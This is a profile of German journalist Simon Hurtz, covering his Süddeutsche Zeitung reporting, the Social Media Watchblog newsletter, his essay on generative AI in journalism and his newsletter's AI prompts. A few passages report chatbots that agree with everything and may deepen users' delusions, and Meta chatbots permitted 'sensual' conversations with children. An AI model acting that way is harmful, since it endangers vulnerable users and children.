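# Simon Hurtz (Simon Berlin): a German journalist on platforms and AI

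## Who is Simon Hurtz, and what has he reported on?

Simon Hurtz is a German journalist who writes about social media and artificial intelligence (AI). He reports for a general readership at the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a national daily newspaper based in Munich. He also writes a paid newsletter, the Social Media Watchblog, with its founder, Martin Fehrensen. Many of the newsletter's subscribers, including publishers, government departments and technology companies, deal with platforms professionally. Platforms are online services, such as Facebook and TikTok, that host what their users post and decide what others see.

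He appears under two surnames, Hurtz and Berlin. Older pages call him Simon Hurtz, and Fehrensen has used that name for the colleague who often writes issues of the Social Media Watchblog newsletter. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's more recent profile, *Simon Berlin*, describes an SZ reporter who writes the same newsletter with Fehrensen, which connects the two names. The profile does not cover his education, his journalism training or the year he began at the SZ.

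He writes about subjects that the paper's digital and finance team covers. Jannis Brühl, who leads the team, has written about AI and the large technology companies for ten years, according to a conference biography, Medientage München's *Jannis Brühl*. The paper's digital reporting also covers IT security. Max Muth, who has covered digital affairs there since 2018, writes about subjects from ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) to the ethics of AI, according to Journalismfund Europe's *Max Muth*.

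In an essay for the SZ around the spring of 2022, Hurtz objected to the habit in public debate of making algorithms the scapegoat for more or less everything going wrong in society. He meant the programs that choose and rank what each user of a platform sees. He quoted the essay soon afterwards in *Meta will mehr TikTok wagen* (roughly, "Meta wants to risk more TikTok"), an issue of the newsletter Social Media Watchblog. Most of that issue is written as "we", but the passage about the essay switches to "ich (Simon)", so the view is clearly his.

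According to the quoted lines, blaming algorithms reduces a complicated reality to a few supposed causes. On this view, right-wing populism and conspiracy stories would exist without social media, and locking away every platform's algorithms would not make people more peaceful or the world more harmonious.

The second point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much ranking algorithms add to the problem, which is usually what people who worry about them want to know. Lung cancer would exist without cigarettes too, but that doesn't tell us how much of it cigarettes cause. The third point is more relevant because it is a prediction about what would happen without the algorithms. It is also much harder to establish, and the quoted lines contain no evidence for it.

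The newsletter issue containing the quotation gives some of the missing argument, though in a collective voice. Social Media Watchblog argued that many warnings about recommendation systems radicalising their users had, in hindsight, turned out to be horror stories. The issue's weekend reading list included a paper on YouTube whose title attributes part of extremist videos' traffic to subscriptions and links from other sites. If that is right, some viewers seek out these videos, and changing the recommendations would not stop them.

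The newsletter still called the algorithms' influence large and in part troubling. The issue was prompted by a plan to give them more power. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had announced that the company's Facebook and Instagram feeds would rely less on the "social graph", the friends and accounts a person has chosen to follow. AI would instead recommend posts from anywhere on the service, including from strangers. TikTok already worked this way. It recommends posts to new users from the first second, even if they have no friends there, based mainly on how people behave on the platform and what is currently spreading.

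Users used to do much of the filtering through their own choices. Now that those choices count for less, more depends on what the company trains its system on and which measure of success it sets for the system. The newsletter suspected that Meta would give more weight to the time people spend and how often they react than to their mental health or the good of society. It also cited studies in which exaggerated, misleading or false claims provoked especially strong emotions, and therefore many reactions. A system that rewards reactions could spread such claims far beyond their original audience.

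The best evidence in the issue is a temporary change Facebook made to its ranking after the 2020 US election, which gave reputable news outlets more weight and reduced the reach of dubious sources. Developers asked whether this "nicer" feed could stay, but Facebook soon returned to the old weighting.

This episode is compatible with the essay but limits what the essay can show. Facebook could change what its users saw by changing the ranking, so it could be held to account for that ranking. The episode provides no measure of whether users became calmer or less prone to conspiracy stories. Hurtz's objection works well against the claim that algorithms explain populism, but it does little to excuse a company from questions about how it sets its algorithms.

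According to his Heinrich Böll Foundation profile, Hurtz aims to explain the social and political impact of technology so that his parents can understand it. The language in the quoted part of the essay meets that standard. "Algorithm" is its only technical word, and its only image is the *Giftschrank*, the locked cabinet where a pharmacy keeps its poisons. A reader with no interest in technology could follow the argument and disagree with it. But the quoted lines don't explain how a ranking algorithm selects content, which a reader needs to know to judge whether Hurtz is right to play down its effects. The newsletter issue does explain this, but for readers who can be expected to understand "social graph" and long quotations from Zuckerberg in untranslated English.

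In the newsletter issue, the writers asked whether hours of TikTok are good for teenagers, then warned themselves against the cultural pessimism of their parents' generation, which had predicted that television would give children square eyes and mushy brains. They added that a few hours too many in front of the set seemed to have done less harm than feared.

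## What is the Social Media Watchblog, and what is Hurtz's part in it?

Martin Fehrensen founded the Social Media Watchblog on his own around 2012. Hurtz joined later and became one of its regular authors, then its co-publisher.

The main source for the early years is *„Social Media Watchblog“. Beitrag zu einer besser informierten Gesellschaft*, an article by Fehrensen from early 2019. He started the newsletter because he felt that no publication dealt specifically with how social media, politics, the press and society affect one another. He ran it as a freelancer at first, and it grew into a collective, with seven young colleagues looking after it and shaping its content. In autumn 2018 the whole newsletter became paid, and Fehrensen made writing it his main job. His colleagues kept helping, and he names Hurtz as one who fairly often writes issues himself.

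Fehrensen writes that he founded the newsletter himself, seven years earlier, and the group of authors comes only later in his account. This conflicts with some descriptions of Hurtz as a co-founder. Hurtz may have belonged to that group, but Fehrensen doesn't list its members or say when Hurtz joined. It is certain only that Hurtz was writing for the newsletter by early 2019.

The press release *„Newsfluence“* from dfv Mediengruppe, which publishes the trade magazine Horizont, lists both men as the Watchblog's publishers (*Herausgeber*). The release is undated, but it refers to Twitter, which was renamed X in July 2023, so Hurtz was probably a publisher before then.

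### Who pays, and for what

Fehrensen said that a handful of unelected companies set the rules for how politicians, businesses and everyone else communicate, and that the newsletter's purpose was to explain what those companies were doing. He was only marginally interested in marketing, but admitted that most of his readers still wanted to know whether Facebook was any good for winning readers or customers.

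The strongest recent response had been to Facebook's decision to give ordinary users more room in its News Feed and professional media much less. Some publishers had built whole departments to reach people on Facebook, and for them an early, accurate explanation of such a change was worth paying for.

In early 2019 the newsletter had about 3,000 paying readers. A large share of them came through company subscriptions, and Fehrensen gave the public broadcasters ZDF and Deutsche Welle and the SZ as examples. So the newspaper Hurtz reports for has also been a customer of the newsletter he writes. That isn't improper, but it's useful to keep in mind when reading the newsletter's judgements of how German publishers behave online.

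A newsletter with this kind of income doesn't need a mass audience. Unlike a site financed by advertising, the Watchblog earns nothing from extra readers unless they join. Fehrensen linked the price to a fairly narrow readership.

The Social Media Watchblog still has to find new members, and it has used the platforms to do so. In *Twitter und die Times*, an issue from April 2022, it raffled three copies of a handbook on social media for public authorities among readers who recommended the newsletter on Twitter, Instagram or LinkedIn.

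Besides receiving the issues, which the authors call briefings, members can join a Slack group that the authors describe as their virtual newsroom. The group has a research feed with every link the authors come across in their work. In May 2022 Social Media Watchblog reported 486 articles in 30 days, about sixteen a day. There were also monthly lectures for members.

Fehrensen wrote that he got ideas from talking with readers on Slack every day and learned what people were debating inside their organisations. He seldom found the platforms' press releases and invitations useful, and said that nobody from the newsletter would attend when Facebook opened a new office in Berlin. The newsletter's writers did talk regularly to the companies' German representatives, by phone or off the record, but got little they could quote.

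The Heinrich Böll Foundation's undated profile of Hurtz gives a higher readership figure of more than 7,000 subscribers. The readership very likely grew, but the two figures don't establish that it more than doubled, because they may not count the same thing. Fehrensen counted paying readers, many of whom shared a company's subscription. The foundation includes organisations among the subscribers, so it isn't clear whether a publisher with fifty readers counts as one subscriber or fifty. The newsletter's earnings can't be worked out from either figure.

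### The Sandberg briefing

A typical briefing has one long analysis followed by short news items. In June 2022, for example, Social Media Watchblog's *Sheryl Sandberg verlässt das Metaverse* covered Sandberg's announcement that she was stepping down as Meta's chief operating officer after fourteen years as the company's second most powerful person. It opened with the news in a few sentences. Before any analysis, it disclosed that the writers had seen Sandberg at conferences and on calls with other reporters but had never spoken to her personally. They were relying on her public statements and on American journalists who knew her better, whom they listed by name.

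The longest part deals with why Sandberg left and covers her loss of power in the most detail. The New York Times had reported a year earlier that her relationship with Mark Zuckerberg suffered during the Trump presidency, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that the share of Facebook's staff under her had fallen to 31%. Other managers had taken over parts of her job. She had only a minor role when Zuckerberg presented the company's new name and his plans for the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds.

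She had also thought about leaving before. In 2019 she conceded to Steven Levy of Wired that bad timing had kept her in the job. First the company's stock market launch went wrong, then Trump won, and then Facebook slid into a crisis that she wanted to help end. In 2022 she gave a more cheerful explanation, saying that she wanted time for her foundation and trusted the team she had built. The article suggested that all of these explanations might be true.

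They did rule out the explanation in the Wall Street Journal, which had linked Sandberg's departure to an internal investigation that included a review of whether she had used company resources to help plan her wedding. Meta denied any connection, and they wrote that for once they had no doubt the company was right. Their reasons, taken from Casey Newton, who writes the American newsletter Platformer, were that Sandberg was going to stay in her post for several more months and then keep a seat on the board, and that no other outlet had reproduced the Journal's reporting.

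Newton's point about the board is a good argument against the idea that Meta forced her out, but it does little to rule out the weaker suggestion that the investigation added to her own wish to leave. The silence of other newspapers is weak evidence so soon after a story breaks. "Probably not" would have been a fair verdict. Complete certainty seems too strong for authors who had just explained that they had no direct knowledge of her.

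The issue's assessment of Sandberg's legacy is more careful. Following Newton, it divides her time at Facebook into two halves. In the first, she turned a start-up into an enormously profitable company, and founders began to speak of "finding a Sheryl". Most of the failures came in the second, after her husband's sudden death in 2015 and Trump's election in 2016. They include her denial that Facebook bore responsibility for the storming of the US Capitol.

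In brackets, the issue expresses little faith in the theory that Russian trolls and the data firm Cambridge Analytica decided the 2016 election, and says Facebook was hurt because the public believed it. The remark resembles Hurtz's objection, in his SZ essay a few months earlier, that people blame technology for political results with many causes. But the issue is unsigned and uses "we" throughout, so the remark could equally be Fehrensen's.

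According to the analysis's closing passage, headed "Be smart", Sandberg, by then a billionaire, would be fine. Meta faced an uncertain future, and Zuckerberg did not plan to fill her role again.

The news items that follow are mostly a few sentences long, with a link to the original report and often a joke. According to one, installations of the audio app Clubhouse in the first five months of the year had fallen by 80% from the same period a year earlier, from 19 million to 3.8 million. Others cover small changes that matter mainly to people who run accounts for a living, such as Instagram's new 90-second limit for short videos. Under the heading "Follow the money", six of the nine items concern advertising or online shopping. That is a lot for a newsletter that had placed marketing at the edge of its interests three years earlier, and it fits what Fehrensen had noticed about his readers.

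The same issue ends with a note about how the authors worked. They had tried for years to deliver on Tuesday and Thursday mornings but had often managed only Wednesday and Friday. They had learned from about twenty conversations with readers and several surveys that Friday was a bad day, because many people had no time left for a text that often ran to more than 20,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 words.

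They considered sending the news and the analysis separately but dropped the idea when readers said they valued having both. From issue 800, the briefing would arrive at three in the afternoon instead, which also meant less night work and fewer 5 a.m. starts to add the latest news from the United States.

### Podcast, teaching and the question of Twitter

Hurtz and Fehrensen were the guests on the first episode of "Newsfluence", a podcast in which Horizont's editor-in-chief, Eva-Maria Schmidt, and her team ask media professionals how quality journalism can work on social media. The dfv Mediengruppe planned twenty episodes, one every two weeks, with practical advice for journalists who want their news to reach more people. The two publishers discussed the power of social media and how journalists should use Twitter, including for their reporting.

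Their joint view of journalists on Twitter is easier to find in the newsletter. A memo from Dean Baquet, then the top editor of the New York Times, prompted the April 2022 issue. Baquet told his staff that having a Twitter account was now optional, encouraged those who stayed to spend much less time there, promised help against harassment, and banned tweets attacking colleagues' work.

Social Media Watchblog urged others to copy the Times's help against harassment but was more sceptical about the rules on what staff may write. In its writers' experience, such guidelines rarely matter from day to day, because nobody stops to look up the newsroom's standards before posting a tweet. Clear rules make it easier to discipline someone afterwards, they wrote, but the Times's requirement that posts reflect its values was vague, and prominent reporters had broken the guidelines the paper had had since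 2017. They concluded that an employer would do better to have no rules than to enforce them only against interns and trainees while star reporters ignore them.

The point about unequal enforcement is the strongest part of this. The record since 2017 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't include tweets that reporters decided not to send. The issue also quotes an interview in which Baquet said he had to remind staff of the rules "pretty frequently", or words to that effect. So there was some enforcement, but it was unclear whether it applied to the people at the top.

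The overview drew partly on its writers' own experience. They are journalists who said they keep questioning their own presence on social media, and they had found while teaching seminars at universities and journalism schools that the subject interested many people in the profession. They deliberately kept the overview rough for readers outside journalism. They also warned that the American debate only partly applies to Germany, because Twitter mattered more in the United States and American newsrooms have a different idea of neutrality.

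### His role in 2026

The May 2022 issue contains a passage Hurtz marked as his own, so he was an active author that spring. His role in 2026 is less clear, because the Heinrich Böll Foundation's statement that he writes the newsletter with Fehrensen is undated.

Two other pages mention only Fehrensen. An undated entry in the directory of the publishing service Ghost describes the Watchblog as a newsletter on the changing digital public sphere, curated by Fehrensen. In *Das Beste des Tages*, Fehrensen (2026) interviewed the entrepreneur Philip Siefer on 4 November about an app in which exactly two people tell each other the best moment of their day. Fehrensen has the only byline and introduces the conversation in the first person singular ("ich").

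The interview is weak evidence about whether Hurtz still writes the newsletter. It is part of a series called "Status-Update", in which a guest answers a list of questions, and one person can easily produce that format alone. It differs from the 2022 briefings, in which two authors shared an unsigned "we". The directory entry is slightly stronger evidence because it describes the newsletter as a whole, but it is one promotional line and may simply name the founder. Neither shows that Hurtz has left. Fehrensen was clearly still running the newsletter in November 2026, but it is unclear whether Hurtz was still writing it with him.

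## How did he come to cover AI, and what does he say about it?

In spring 2022, Hurtz and Fehrensen still covered AI as part of their reporting on platforms. Their newsletter explained how Meta wanted to use it to pick posts by strangers to show users. By 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, Hurtz was writing about AI as a subject in its own right. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medienwelt* (2023), an issue of Tendenz, the magazine of Bavaria's media regulator, led with his essay on what generative AI, which produces text and images on request, would do to journalism.

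The magazine's note on its contributors describes him as a writer on the SZ's digital team who works from Berlin, gives talks and teaches at two journalism schools, the Deutsche Journalistenschule and the Henri-Nannen-Schule. It doesn't mention a specialty. Two years later, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *2025 Cohort of Transatlantic Media Fellows* (2025) listed social media and AI as his specialties.

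Neither the essay nor the foundation's profile explains why he took up AI, but the essay places it in a history he knew well. He wrote that many publishers noticed too late how badly the internet threatened their business, and that some of them then thought Facebook would rescue journalism, while Mark Zuckerberg had other aims. He described AI as the third wave, which this time everybody wanted to surf. On that account, AI wasn't a big change of subject for a reporter who had followed what Facebook did to publishers.

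### Jobs and "good enough" journalism

Hurtz begins the essay by predicting that AI will put some journalists out of work, perhaps including people reading his text, and he calls this prediction a punch in the stomach. He doesn't think the machines are better, and he wrote that what generative AI had produced by then had little to do with journalism. He saw the danger in managers who wanted to replace people with it. "Once again", he wrote, the problem was people exploiting the technology, not the technology itself. He had written something similar about algorithms a year earlier.

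He is skeptical of large forecasts of job losses from AI, such as Goldman Sachs's estimate that 300 million jobs could go, and calls the methods behind that figure questionable. He preferred the example of Axel Springer, the German media company that publishes the tabloid Bild. In May 2023 its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said that generative AI would either improve journalism or destroy it. A month later Döpfner told staff in an internal email that the company would have to part with colleagues whose tasks AI and other digital processes would replace.

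Unions, trade associations and publishers agreed at the time that AI must not replace editors. Hurtz called this aim noble but unrealistic. He expected other media companies to copy Springer, IBM and British Telecom, and to present savings they had planned anyway as an "AI offensive". He wrote that companies had never before been able to look so modern while cutting jobs.

That last point weakens his opening example. If companies present ordinary cuts as AI-driven, then Döpfner's email is poor evidence that AI was the reason at Springer, especially since Döpfner also named other digital processes in it. Hurtz partly concedes this when he adds that the people affected won't care why they lost their jobs. That may be true, but the reason matters to anyone estimating how many jobs AI will eliminate.

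His better argument is that a language model's output only has to be good enough for people to mistake it for journalism. He wrote that no model could research, write or lay out pages as well and as reliably as a human, either then or in five years' time. But from a manager's point of view, a model has other advantages: it doesn't strike, doesn't found a works council and runs around the clock. Where each company set the threshold for "good enough", he argued, would shape the whole industry.

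Hurtz gives no reasons for his five-year forecast, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A manager may use the models even if they stay mediocre, and will be more tempted to if they improve. The essay doesn't address what happens if a model becomes as good as a journalist at some part of the job. Readers would then lose nothing when a company automated that part, and Hurtz would need an objection other than quality.

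He cited CNET as an example of a threshold set too low. In early 2023 the American site ran dozens of AI-written advice articles on personal finance, full of errors and plagiarism, under the name "CNET Money Team". BuzzFeed and Gizmodo were also experimenting with articles written entirely by AI, and any labels on them were small. Hurtz wanted media companies to set their own guidelines for using AI, which he compared to dams against a flood. Matthias Kurp wrote about state regulation in the same issue of the magazine.

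He wasn't against automation. Newsrooms had begun using AI to transcribe interviews more than ten years earlier, and later used it to write short, highly standardised texts such as sports reports. They also used it to filter spam and abusive comments and to search quantities of documents that would take people years to read. He proposed judging each task by whether a newsroom can automate it without losing quality.

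He also questioned his own worry, arguing that many guides, recipes and reviews exist only so that people will find them on Google, and already sound as if a machine wrote them. He asked whether it would be so bad if AI explained where to watch a match on television.

He replies that hundreds of new sites were using ChatGPT and similar models to publish more articles than people could write. Some spread propaganda, but most just wanted to earn money from automatically placed advertising. He argues that a publisher that competes with them will lose, because someone with fewer scruples will always produce more for less. Advertising prices would keep falling, and publishers would soon be unable to live on a large audience alone. Good journalism could then move behind paywalls, leaving everyone who can't or won't pay with bare news and AI-generated trivia.

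This answers the objection quite well. One automated television guide does little harm, but a publisher that depends on such texts is competing with people who can produce them for almost nothing. The prediction also suits Hurtz, who co-publishes a newsletter for paying members, but he treats the move behind paywalls as a loss for the public rather than as a business plan.

### Dependence and fakes

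Apart from the loss of credibility, Hurtz named two risks. One was that publishers would become dependent on AI companies as they had on Facebook. The fashionable media start-ups that had counted on Facebook were by then bankrupt or struggling. OpenAI and Google were seeking partnerships with publishers mainly to earn money. He considered that legitimate, as long as nobody had illusions about it.

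He advised journalists to try the technology without becoming dependent on it, and cited Bloomberg, which was developing its own models with specialised data. Bloomberg, which sells expensive financial data to banks, can afford to train a model, but most regional newspapers can't. His stronger point was that developers also depend on journalism, as one source of the large amounts of good text they need. So far they had taken it without paying, but the first lawsuits were under way in the United States, and publishers, like screenwriters and authors' associations, wanted payment.

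The other risk was fakes. Hurtz expected that almost anyone who could use a smartphone would soon be able to make convincing forgeries with little effort. He didn't expect them to fool large numbers of people. He wrote that the influence of such disinformation was more likely to be overrated, and that despite Photoshop and deepfakes the often predicted chaos had not arrived "(yet)". He was more concerned that people would trust real recordings less once they couldn't tell them from fakes by looking, and that this distrust would also affect journalists who document events.

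The mechanism is plausible, but he offers no figures on whether trust had fallen. The two halves of his argument are also in some tension. If few people fall for fakes, one reason may be that they judge a picture by who published it rather than how it looks. They could then keep trusting photographs in a newspaper they know, however good forgeries become.

Hurtz concludes that good journalism will become more important, because somebody has to separate lies from facts. He wrote that language models don't win the trust of informants, report from war zones or write empathetic portraits, and that they put known facts together but create no new knowledge. That last claim has dated badly as a general description of the technology. The examples of informants and war zones have held up better, since they depend on a person being there. But a greater need for journalism doesn't mean that more people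 will pay for it, and his own passage on advertising and paywalls gives reasons to think many won't.

### The 2025 fellowship

Hurtz was one of two digital policy fellows in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's Transatlantic Media Fellowship in 2025. The foundation published the list of that year's eight fellows on 22 May 2025. According to its profile of Hurtz, he and Fehrensen were still writing the newsletter together at that time.

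According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the fellowship funded journalists based in Germany to research a story about the United States or Canada, with $4,000 for reporting there or $1,500 for online interviews. A first draft was due by 15 October 2025, and the story had to be published by the end of the year, at least on the foundation's website. It isn't clear which kind of fellowship Hurtz had or what he published from it.

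Hurtz's topic was probably "AI threats to youth." The Heinrich Böll Foundation listed it among the group's topics when it announced the fellows on the social network Bluesky, but didn't say whose it was. The other digital policy fellow, Julia Belzig, was working on access to abortion, and Hurtz is the only one of the eight whose profile names AI as a subject he covers.

### The newsletter on bubbles and psychosis

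That summer the newsletter covered similar questions. In August 2025 Social Media Watchblog described its previous several weeks of coverage as rather heavy reading. One briefing, on macroeconomics, was titled "Natürlich ist KI eine Blase" ("Of course AI is a bubble"), and another, on mental health, "Wahn, Psychosen, Suizid: Die dunkelste Seite von KI" ("Delusions, psychoses, suicide: the darkest side of AI"). The August issue presents both as the newsletter's work and doesn't attribute them to either author.

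A financial bubble means that investors are paying more than future profits will justify, so a product can be useful even in a bubble. A few weeks after calling AI a bubble, the newsletter's August issue recommended a long list of AI tools that the two journalists behind it used themselves. They had cheap subscriptions to three services, including one bundled with Google's Pixel phones and another that Deutsche Telekom had given its customers free for a year. They planned to keep only one service once those offers ran out, and they saw little benefit for most people in paying for several. Two subscribers are too few to judge a market by, but customers like these are a problem for companies that need subscription income to grow.

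It is hard to establish whether chatbots cause psychosis. A person who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot because of the illness, and a chatbot that agrees with everything may then make the delusions worse. It was still uncertain whether a chatbot can bring on delusions in someone with no earlier mental illness, because the evidence was mostly individual cases. A company's responsibility doesn't depend entirely on the answer, since a product can be dangerous for vulnerable people without harming anyone else.

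The newsletter's August issue also covered chatbots and young people in its short news items. One reported that an American prosecutor was investigating whether chatbots from Meta and Character.AI, a service offering artificial companions, endangered young people, for instance by giving supposed health advice. Another covered the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz's discovery that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. The newsletter called the findings shocking, to put it mildly, and said Character.AI developed its characters unscrupulously.

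### Four rules for using AI

The main part of the August briefing was meant to be lighter. Social Media Watchblog described the tools and prompts (written instructions to a model) that its authors used, and began with four rules they had set themselves:

- Think first, then ask AI.
- AI output alone is not a source.
- Sensitive data has no place in an AI system.
- Apart from translations, they never adopt AI-generated text, at work or in private.

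The rule on data is stricter than the advice that follows it. Later in the issue, the authors recommend AI for analysing sensitive documents and transcribing recordings, provided the model runs on the user's own computer, which programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make possible. They wrote that local models can't match those on the companies' servers, but the data stays on the user's computer. Their real objection is to sending sensitive material to somebody else's server, and a rule against that would have been clearer.

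The exception for translations is larger than it looks. The authors had set up customised versions of ChatGPT to turn English quotations into natural German. Small changes in wording do the most damage in quotations, because readers take a quotation for what the person said. In their standing instructions, the authors told the models never to falsify quotations. But in the translation prompt, they also asked for the most common and natural phrasing, and told the model to choose the most likely meaning when the English was ambiguous. It was to note the ambiguity in brackets only if the context didn't settle the matter. A politician's deliberately vague answer could therefore come out clearer in German than in English. A journalist who compares the translation with the original would catch this, and both authors regularly work with English sources.

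### The fact-checking prompt

The most elaborate prompt in the issue is called "Factchecker". It tells the model to act as a professional fact-checker, investigative journalist and linguistic analyst, and then to work through an article in eight steps:

1. Pick out the important claims, ignoring minor details and matters of style.
2. Compare each claim with good, current outside sources, such as peer-reviewed research, reputable news outlets or official data, and never use the article itself as evidence.
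3. Give each claim one of six verdicts: true, mostly true, partly true, misleading, false or unverifiable.
4. Justify the verdict in one or two sentences and cite the single best source, with title, date and link.
5. Sort the claims by verdict, beginning with the true ones.
6. Score the credibility of the whole text from 0 to 100 and explain the score in a sentence.
7. Point out bias, faulty logic and manipulative techniques.
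8. Suggest how the reader can check the text further or share it responsibly.

The model answers with a table in the language of the article. If evidence for a claim is lacking, it must mark the claim as unverifiable and explain why.

Several of these instructions are sensible. A model that may answer "unverifiable" should be less likely to guess, and links let the journalist open the sources, which the rule about sources requires anyway. The score is less useful because the prompt doesn't define it, so an article with nine correct details and one false central claim could get 90 or 20. The sorting is also odd for a fact-checker, since it puts false claims near the bottom of the table.

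There is also a technical problem. The authors usually ran their prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model, with its reasoning function switched off. They therefore ended the prompt with an instruction to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, which they wrote can improve the results of such models. This helps mainly because a model writes in sequence and can build on the steps it has already written. But they also told the model to hide all intermediate reasoning, and their table puts each verdict before its justification. A model without a separate reasoning stage then has to choose "true" or "false" before writing anything about the evidence. Putting the justification first would have been an easy improvement.

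A prompt also can't give a model access to the web. If the program running the model has no search function, the model can only answer from its training data and the open page, and it may invent the links. The briefing gives no figures on how often the verdicts were right. It does warn that guides like it are mostly inspiration and that readers have to test for themselves what works.

They said that, in their experience, the opening role in their prompts ("act like a professional fact-checker") wasn't really necessary, but they had put it back because OpenAI's own tool for improving prompts always added one.

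Another prompt, "Devil's Advocate", borrowed from David Bauer's web page on how he uses AI, asks for the strongest arguments against a text. The model must question the text's assumptions and methods, name credible opponents, separate peer-reviewed research from expert comment and anecdotes, and acknowledge where the original argument has merit. This prompt is less risky than the fact-checker because a journalist can judge a counterargument by thinking about it, while the reliability of a "true" verdict depends on the search behind it.

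### The tools of August 2025

The authors' impression that month was that ChatGPT was the best product, Claude had the best models, and Gemini was the best integrated, especially for people who use Android and many Google services. They used the search service Perplexity mainly to get access to the more powerful models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Their own instructions had worked well with OpenAI's earlier models, 4o and o3, but needed revising for the new GPT-5.

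They were sceptical about browsers with built-in AI. They had been trying Perplexity's browser, Comet, and saw potential in the idea, but for the time being they saw it more as a place to experiment with things that might work in a few months. Most tasks were still quicker to do by hand.

Google's NotebookLM impressed them more. Users upload documents, ask questions about them, and get answers with footnotes linking to the original passages. They found that it produced much less nonsense than ordinary chatbots because it relied only on the documents provided. They used it to find the relevant parts of research papers, and had also uploaded hundreds of their own briefings to check what they had already written on a subject. They dismissed its automatically generated podcasts and mind maps as a gimmick that impresses only briefly.

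Much of their other use of AI helped them decide what to read or listen to. Two services sent them daily summaries of podcasts they followed for work, so they could tell which episodes were worth hearing in full. A reading app summarised long articles they had saved months or years before, which helped them decide whether to shortlist or archive each one. A journalist can still miss a story this way if a bad summary leads them to skip the article, because they won't see what the summary got wrong.

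Their best example was identifying someone with a background in forensic psychiatry whom OpenAI had hired but not publicly named. They had ChatGPT and Gemini search for clues every day for weeks, until they received a notification. A LinkedIn profile and posts in OpenAI's forum had revealed the person's identity. They wrote that a simple Google alert would not have been enough and that searching by hand would have been tedious. Two years earlier, Hurtz had written that language models only put known facts together, which was what this search required.
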